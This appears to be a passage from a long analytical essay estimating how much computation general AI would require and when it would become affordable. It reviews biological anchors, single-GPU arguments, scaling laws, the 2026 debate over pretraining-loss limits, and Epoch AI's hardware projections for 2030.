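In 2020 that much computation cost roughly $10 million. Cotra thought that if it were enough, some company would already have spent the money and transformed the economy. She therefore put the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, reasoning that networks need far more experience than people and lack a baby's inherited sense of faces, objects and language. After ruling out the amounts developers had already tried, and giving less weight to those slightly above them, she arrived at the 10²⁸ in the table.

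Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 500 times the lifetime figure. Even if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, Grok 4 used five times the resulting lifetime total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet GPT-5, from the same year as Grok 4, still fell far short of a well-educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. So these training methods very probably turn computation into general ability less efficiently than a child does.

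10²⁴ FLOP may still be enough to train AGI. Children learn with about that much, if the brain estimate is right, and a better learning method might too, given a good enough starting point. The anchor that Cotra actually used hasn't been ruled out either, since Grok 4 reached only half of 10²⁷ FLOP and a twentieth of 10²⁸. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP also doesn't mean that AGI must be close. A developer can reach any total by training a small network for longer, and the total doesn't measure what the network can remember or learn.

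### From a requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times the world's wealth. Cotra expected three trends to make the training affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better software would halve the computation required every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

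Her starting point implies 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, close to what Grok 4 used. The medium-horizon median is about 26 doublings above that. Her three trends together add about 1.3 doublings a year, so the requirement becomes affordable around 2045, or slightly later once the spending cap takes effect. The short-horizon median is lower by a factor of three thousand but becomes affordable only nine years earlier, around 2036. Changing the growth rates would shift all of these dates.

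With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gives a 10 percent chance that the computation is affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten found that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the result. Her assumption about software has proved the least accurate, because software improved far faster than she expected.

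Cotra also assumed that AI does little to speed up its own development before the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model drops this assumption and lets systems that fall short of AGI take over part of the research on AI. The requirement then falls faster and computing power grows faster, which brings more capable systems that take over more of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The change is only ten years, presumably because much of the wait comes before AI is good enough to help.

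### The tournament forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model where the questions matched its inputs closely enough.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
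|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2 years, slower after 2040 | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better software halves the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These answers move the median date to about 2090 and lower the chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 from 46 percent to 20 percent. The slow growth in spending accounts for more of the change than any other input.

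The spending forecast was badly wrong. It started at $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, which puts the largest training run of 2050 at about $300 million. Grok 4's run in 2025 used the equivalent of roughly 350 million H100-hours, so it exceeded that sum if an hour cost more than 86 cents. By 2023 the tournament's forecast for the largest run of 2024 was already too low. Its price forecast had also failed, partly because some forecasters used outdated data. Cotra's own price forecast was off too, but by less.

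The superforecasters did better on software, where they expected faster progress than Cotra. But their question was about image recognition, a narrow task on which progress is easier to make and to measure.

Nobody asked the forecasters how much computation a transformative model would need, so the 2090 date combines their inputs with Cotra's model, and they might well reject it. When the institute asked them directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 percent, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35 percent. They evidently doubted that affordable computation would be enough. That doubt may be reasonable, but the tournament's errors on spending and prices are not evidence for it.

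### Does the brain carry any information about the cost?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation is worthless. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either a brain or a future AGI does its computing.

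The argument succeeds against anyone who treats a biological total as the amount of computation the first AGI will likely use. It is weaker against an estimate of what would be enough. Carlsmith's count of FLOP/s describes a model of the brain's signals that a computer could run, whereas a figure in watts doesn't show how to build anything. The biological evidence is weakest on training, because nothing about neurons shows that adjusting 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters a certain number of times will produce a mind. Cotra has to take that from machine learning.

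Yudkowsky also argues that the requirement depends on what engineers know, which changes in jumps. When Moravec wrote in 1988, AI researchers mostly wrote programs and ran them, so he had no reason to allow for a training stage needing millions of times as much computation as a single use. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to get better results from one much larger model. Deep networks did not yet train properly in 2006, so that year's methods could not have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computation, although Cotra's rate of software progress would imply that they could.

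This is a sound objection to assuming that software progress reduces the compute needed at a steady rate across several decades. Within the era of deep learning, that assumption has worked well. According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method as of 2026 had been large enough to overturn it.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, concedes much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error, so he uses the calculation as a bound. On Cotra's figures, developers could afford almost any training run they might need by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to find something better. He therefore puts the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

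Karnofsky adds in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra never assumed deep learning would be the method. Once an expensive route becomes affordable, somebody may take that route or any cheaper one. So a new method would make her dates too late, which is the direction of error expected from an upper bound.

Karnofsky also answers Yudkowsky's jibe that AI forecasts, including Cotra's, always put AGI thirty years away. He reads Moravec's 1988 forecast as allowing for dates from 2010 to 2020. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, that forecast was impressively good for its time.

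Karnofsky's bound holds only if the expensive route can produce general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that it couldn't, and that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving at around the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work. GPT-5 has since scored about twice as high as the actual GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers had changed the training methods by then, so the result isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's claim.

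Yudkowsky's position also had a flaw, which he admits in the essay. He called Cotra's estimate both uninformative and predictably too high, but an estimate that is predictably too high is informative because it gives an upper bound. He settled on saying that the method shows almost nothing and that, separately, he expected AGI sooner than Cotra estimated.

But Yudkowsky is right that the anchors can't supply a lower bound. Karnofsky also thought it hard to defend a chance above 50 percent for 2036, because long-horizon training would still be too expensive, 15 years might not be enough to assemble the data and training environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new method by then. None of these reasons comes from biology, and the first doesn't apply if short horizons are enough. Yudkowsky's own lower bound is much lower than any of the anchors. He imagines a textbook from the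 future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

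## The view that an ordinary graphics card could run a general intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, could not find any written calculation by Yudkowsky to support his claim about a 1995 home computer. Byrnes defends a weaker claim in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run AGI at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC of 2033 is enough to run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

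He requires an AGI to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, which is a higher standard than most definitions set. But he allows engineers about three years to refine the method after it becomes widely known, so his claim could be true even if the first AGI needs far more hardware. On this view, powerful enough chips have been on sale for years and the missing part is an algorithm.

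### From synapses to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's spike count, which allowed for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He uses 10¹⁴ because he traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation in which every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He keeps Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, though he thinks 0.1 is the better guess.

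He also uses one FLOP per spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He cites a model of cortical neurons in which a group of neighbouring synapses triggers a local spike only if all of them are active together. A computer can work that out with simple ANDs and ORs, which might take much less than one FLOP per spike, although he suspects that real synapses do other things as well. Taking the higher firing rate gives his upper bound:

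10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

He calls this bound very conservative because an engineer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons. In December 2025 he illustrated this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A program that imitated the console perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

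Byrnes thinks this kind of saving could cut the brain's figure by another factor of 100, though he admits he says this "without justification". The console example supports his estimate only partly. The rough imitations needed a clock 120 times slower than the perfect imitation did, but that was still eight times faster than the console's own clock. Their programmers also knew what the console was supposed to do.

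The comparison with the graphics card doesn't depend on that extra factor. An RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, which is close to the upper bound, and is several times faster with lower-precision ones. The bound is a tenth of Carlsmith's middle estimate and within his range, so it is plausible, but his work doesn't support treating it as a ceiling. In early 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for running a human-level AGI was much higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were picturing a much larger language model.

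He also expects the brain to be inefficient at science, since people have hardly evolved since science began. Christiano had made a similar point about chess, which once seemed to require all the abilities of a human mind. Byrnes estimates that networks with fewer than 50 million parameters play chess better than any person, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The comparison is fair for size but not for speed, because chess programs run their network many times for every move.

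### From synapses to 10 gigabytes

Byrnes estimates the memory required from how much an adult knows, using GPT-3 as a yardstick. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of this kind would therefore take up one gigabyte. The areas that store it make up about 10 percent of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. That would fit on a card with 24 gigabytes, which would be thousands of times too small if each synapse needed its own place in memory.

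Ten gigabytes is one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes thinks this ratio is plausible because synapses also calculate, and a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches must each learn to detect edges in their own part of the scene, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere. As a check, he calculates that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would come to the same total, and he thinks even that rate seems rather high.

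The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through everything the person knows 100 times a second. People probably use only a small part of their memory at any moment. Someone may fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories stay unused until something reminds people of them.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change has little effect on his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on an RTX 4090, and even if it did, the card could read that much only ten times a second. A single card is enough only if an AGI needs much less than 100 gigabytes of knowledge, or can keep most of it in the PC's slower main memory.

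### Sparse activity, spare capacity and a possible circle

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about the brain and AI, accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second but denies that a graphics card could process them at its rated speed. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, and the card is fast only on dense blocks of numbers. In his comments on Byrnes's post, he estimates that representing the missing connections as zeros would give the card ten times as many connections to update 100 times a second, which would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the card skipped the zeros, it would have to fetch about one byte from memory for every operation, which would take the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

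Byrnes replies that a programmer need not create a virtual neuron for each real one. For example, a single piece of code might do the work of a column of 100 neurons. Cannell answers that compact storage requires more computation. A small network can store a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out a single point, while a much larger table gives the answer in a few steps.

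Byrnes tests this with GPT-3, which stores knowledge compactly and so ought to need more computation than the brain for each thought. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth of the 3 × 10¹² he estimates for a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds. Using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter reduces the difference to a factor of about three, and Cannell considers the two roughly equal. None of these comparisons shows the large penalty that Cannell's argument implies, but Byrnes counts processing one token as one thought, and nobody has established that the two are equivalent.

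The more serious difficulty is that a network may need spare capacity to learn, even if what it learns would fit in far less. Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas learn from hundreds of times less text than GPT-3, and he attributes this to their much larger number of connections. Byrnes at first doubted that the brain could have a thousand times more capacity than it needs for storage. In 2024 he accepted that learning takes spare capacity, because a learner must track a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence favours a few. This would also explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one.

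Byrnes still guesses that this bookkeeping matters for fewer than 1 percent of spikes, and that an AGI could therefore do the rest of its thinking from a compact store, though no experiment supports that number. He also believes that an AGI must keep learning while in use, and he argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. But an AGI that keeps learning can't discard its spare capacity when training ends, so this requirement makes his claim that a single card is enough harder to defend.

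One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the 10-gigabyte estimate is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything a person needs for language. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain, since he believes that models for speech, images and robot control can each fit in less than one gigabyte. He thinks people outperform language models mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to how people learn.

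That challenge is reasonable, but the estimate still depends on a guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person. If GPT-3 knew only as much as a person, the estimate would be 1,000 gigabytes.

| Assumption | Memory | RTX 4090s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate of 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| His limit since 2024 | 100 GB | 5 |
| A person knows as much as GPT-3 | 1,000 GB | 42 |
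| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 100,000 GB | about 4,200 |

### What one card can run in 2026

Language models small enough to run on one card can be very capable. In 2025 Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on benchmarks. These models had up to 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, a fifth of what Byrnes allowed for GPT-3, and the models are far more capable than GPT-3 was. An RTX 4090 could read all 20 gigabytes 50 times a second, fast enough to write about 15 times as fast as people speak. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024, on a test of short programming exercises.

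Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Even a one-year lag is large. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores only 10 points higher than o1-mini, the company's much weaker small reasoning model from September 2024.

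If the lag has stayed under a year, a gaming card can now run models about as good as GPT-5 on benchmarks. Such small models support Byrnes's belief that knowledge takes little space. But GPT-5 couldn't store new long-term memories, so matching it doesn't show how much memory continual learning would need. Small models also provide little evidence about how much computation training requires, since developers often train them on the output of much larger models.

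### The missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and people went from the savannah to building rockets without any change to it. A person can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, and Byrnes expects no language model will ever do this without human help.

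Byrnes believes the cortex learns almost everything from scratch, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think much of its knowledge is built in. If they are right, engineers would have to supply that knowledge or pay for the training to produce it.

Byrnes expects the right algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. For PaLM, a thousandth is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 at full speed could do in about a year. A brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, his upper bound, would do 25 times as much in its first 20 years, so either the algorithm must be more efficient than the brain or the brain must compute far less than that bound. According to estimates he collects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), language models become three to four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain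 would take five to seven years, but he expects it to come from a single new approach.

If Byrnes is right, today's spending is almost no guide to the minimum cost of AGI. Grok 4's training run would have used 200,000 times as much computation as AGI requires. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train their own AGI once the method was known, and that inspecting large data centres would do little to stop them. Even if training stayed expensive, anyone with a leaked copy could run it at home.

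One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas seldom go unnoticed for years, but says it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. He expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search for a new algorithm. If they instead do much of the searching, the companies with the most computing power have a better chance of finding it first.

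A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match but don't clearly beat the transformer, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But researchers train these designs in much the same way as transformers, so their results don't rule out a better way of learning. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how new the method would have to be, given that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. The more the method shares with present models, the less reason there is to expect a thousandfold saving in compute.

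Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects any new method to work first at enormous scale. In this commenter's view, somebody with a far larger cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had argued in 2023 that a start-up or university group might reach AGI first, because researchers try many more ideas on small machines than on large ones. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still be right about the minimum hardware AGI needs, since engineers might later shrink an AGI that first needed a data centre until it ran on one card.

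## The view that larger versions of present models will do it

Developers may be able to reach AGI without a new algorithm, by training larger networks of the present kind on more data. On this view, the open questions are how much larger the networks must be and whether anyone can build the hardware. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats the supply of useful compute as the most important influence on progress in AI. It also treats performance on broad measures as fairly predictable over short periods, and estimates a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2043.

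### How prediction error falls with scale

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the closer that probability was to 0.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as the parameters, data and computation grow. Such a regularity is called a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

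loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the avoidable error.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the avoidable error is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22, and the loss is 1.91. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes a hundred times the computation and halves the avoidable error, to 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. Halving it again takes roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

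Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example, perplexity drops from 6.8 to 6.1, so the smaller model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and the larger one as if it were choosing among six. The formula doesn't predict what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

### From prediction error to a bound on compute

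In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which connects loss to ability through an imaginary test in which a judge reads some text and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. They assume that if a good judge can't tell, the model is as competent at that kind of writing as the person. A model whose scientific papers pass the test could then do a scientist's work, or at least the written part of it.

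Each token from the model shifts the natural logarithm of the judge's odds by the avoidable error, on average, so the judge needs more tokens when the error is smaller. Odds of ten to one have a logarithm of 2.3, so an ideal judge needs about 2.3 / 0.22 ≈ 10 tokens to detect the smaller model above. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, a model needs an avoidable error of 0.00023. By the formula, that takes about 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP.

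People are much worse than an ideal judge. If a person extracts a tenth as much evidence from each token, the model can make ten times the error, and the requirement drops to about 10³⁷ FLOP. If a person extracts a fiftieth as much, it drops to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early essay on the method, gives 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI, and 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as a central estimate with 2022 algorithms.

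These estimates are upper bounds because a model may become able to do a scientist's work long before it can imitate a scientist's prose perfectly. But they extrapolate a long way from far smaller models, and they are very sensitive to the estimated error floor of 1.69. For the judge who uses a fiftieth of the evidence, the avoidable error has to fall to about 0.012. If the true floor is 1.68, a model that appears to have reached that level has an avoidable error of about 0.022, nearly twice the limit.

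Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns the requirement into a probability for each year, much as Cotra's model does. Epoch AI presents the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs the model with the 2022 tournament's forecasts for investment and algorithms. With those inputs, the model still implies transformative AI by 2070, which the forecasters themselves thought unlikely.

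### What prediction error misses

The main objection to the direct approach is that prediction error is a poor proxy for ability. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the best evidence on this so far, in an argument about how to slow AI development.

Their data concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems or writing code that works. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence comes mostly from pretraining and that other methods largely harness it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are better able to understand and monitor what AI does. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits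 on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on company code that was not in their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the loss curve as evidence that larger and better pretraining still brings gains.

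On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

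The flat part of the curve matters more to the direct approach than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, and he attributes nearly all of the improvement to later stages of training and to reasoning at length before answering.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main evidence, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, sets out, compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's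 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, but their scores differ by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

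The other two drawbacks concern incentives. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of such gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway, as one part of a larger set of limits. They also think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through other kinds of further training.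 Pachocki had himself listed the neglect of progress outside pretraining as a weakness, along with the unknown floor.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use loss to estimate the most a model could do, but less of one for the direct approach, which only requires that a low enough loss guarantee ability. If reinforcement learning adds ability at the same loss, AGI will take less pretraining than the direct approach implies. The approach's estimate may still hold as an upper bound on the pretraining required, but it could be too high by many orders of magnitude.

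The exchange also complicates the idea that progress comes from larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a fifth of the figure for Grok 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

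OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the company was under pressure from competitors, and improving a smaller model was quicker than adding reinforcement learning to a very large one, which takes a lot of testing and specially made data. So the record since 2023 supports the claim that present designs can keep improving, but much of the improvement came from better methods at similar scale.

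### What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take

In 2024, the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asks whether that growth could last until the end of the decade. It concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is likely to be feasible by then, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimates for each possible bottleneck are wide:

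| Bottleneck | Likely supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expects power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100s, each needing 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expects chips to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power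 needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

Six gigawatts is more than a single site is likely to have. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts for nearly 300 centres. A developer could instead spread the training run over several regions. Epoch AI estimates that American data centres for AI will have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and that the largest company will control a third of it. By its estimate, that company could start a single run with 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts. A developer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get more, given three to five years' notice. The equipment to power the chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips.

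The supply of chips depends mainly on advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and on production of the fast memory itself. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training in 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This estimate accounts for developers sharing the supply and using much of it to serve customers. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 13 million H100-equivalents, running for seven months at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed.

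Data could be a tighter limit than chips. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP trains a model with 40 trillion parameters on 800 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expects it to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio could triple the total supply, and developers can also train on the same data more than once. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, the data would still support a run of only 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Model-generated text could add a great deal, but Epoch AI calls this speculative.

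The direct approach would run out of data much sooner than the hardware estimates suggest. Even for the judge who uses only a fiftieth of the evidence, Hoffmann's formula implies about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ training tokens, eight times the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030.

Latency, the delay in each calculation, sets the most distant limit. In each training step, data must pass through every layer of the network and back before the program can update the parameters and start the next step. More chips let each step cover more tokens, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens add little to what the model learns. A larger run therefore needs more steps, which must happen in sequence. Above about 10³² FLOP, a run would take too long unless engineers shorten the delays or find ways to make larger steps useful.

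### The projections against 2026

Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1's training run would put the largest run at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026. Grok 4 nearly reached that in 2025, ahead of this trend. But by mid-2026 no larger run was publicly known, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that some of the best models were well below the trend. A larger run may have taken place, since developers usually keep these figures secret. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still require a training run with 400 times the compute of Grok 4's.

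*What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. The supply of hardware is growing fast, but more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's compute would increase 46-fold in four years, while the largest run, growing fourfold a year, would increase 256-fold. Longer runs can make up part of the difference, but one developer would also have to devote a much larger share of the world's chips to a single model.

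The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was slightly too low for total supply. Its author, Romeo Dean, expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. With growth of 2.6-fold a year from the same starting point, the total would reach 100 million around August 2027. This supports the scenario's assumptions about hardware, but its claims about what AI will do with that hardware depend mostly on other things.

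At Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $2 trillion. An H100 working at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak does about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would take roughly 70 billion H100-hours and cost about $70 billion at one dollar an hour or $210 billion at three. Epoch AI expects developers to need to invest hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, because they must pay for chips, buildings and power before training can begin. Epoch AI mostly leaves aside whether developers will spend that much, which is a separate question from whether the run is physically possible.

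### How many copies the training hardware can run

Once training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run the finished model. This makes an expensive training run easier to justify, since the chips can then run copies of the model as a workforce. It also means that the first AGI would probably soon be one of many. The essay *Counting AGIs* (2024) estimates how many there might be at first.

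A simple version of the calculation divides the 6 FLOP per parameter of training by the 2 of inference. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

copies = 3 × training tokens / tokens one copy writes in the time that training took

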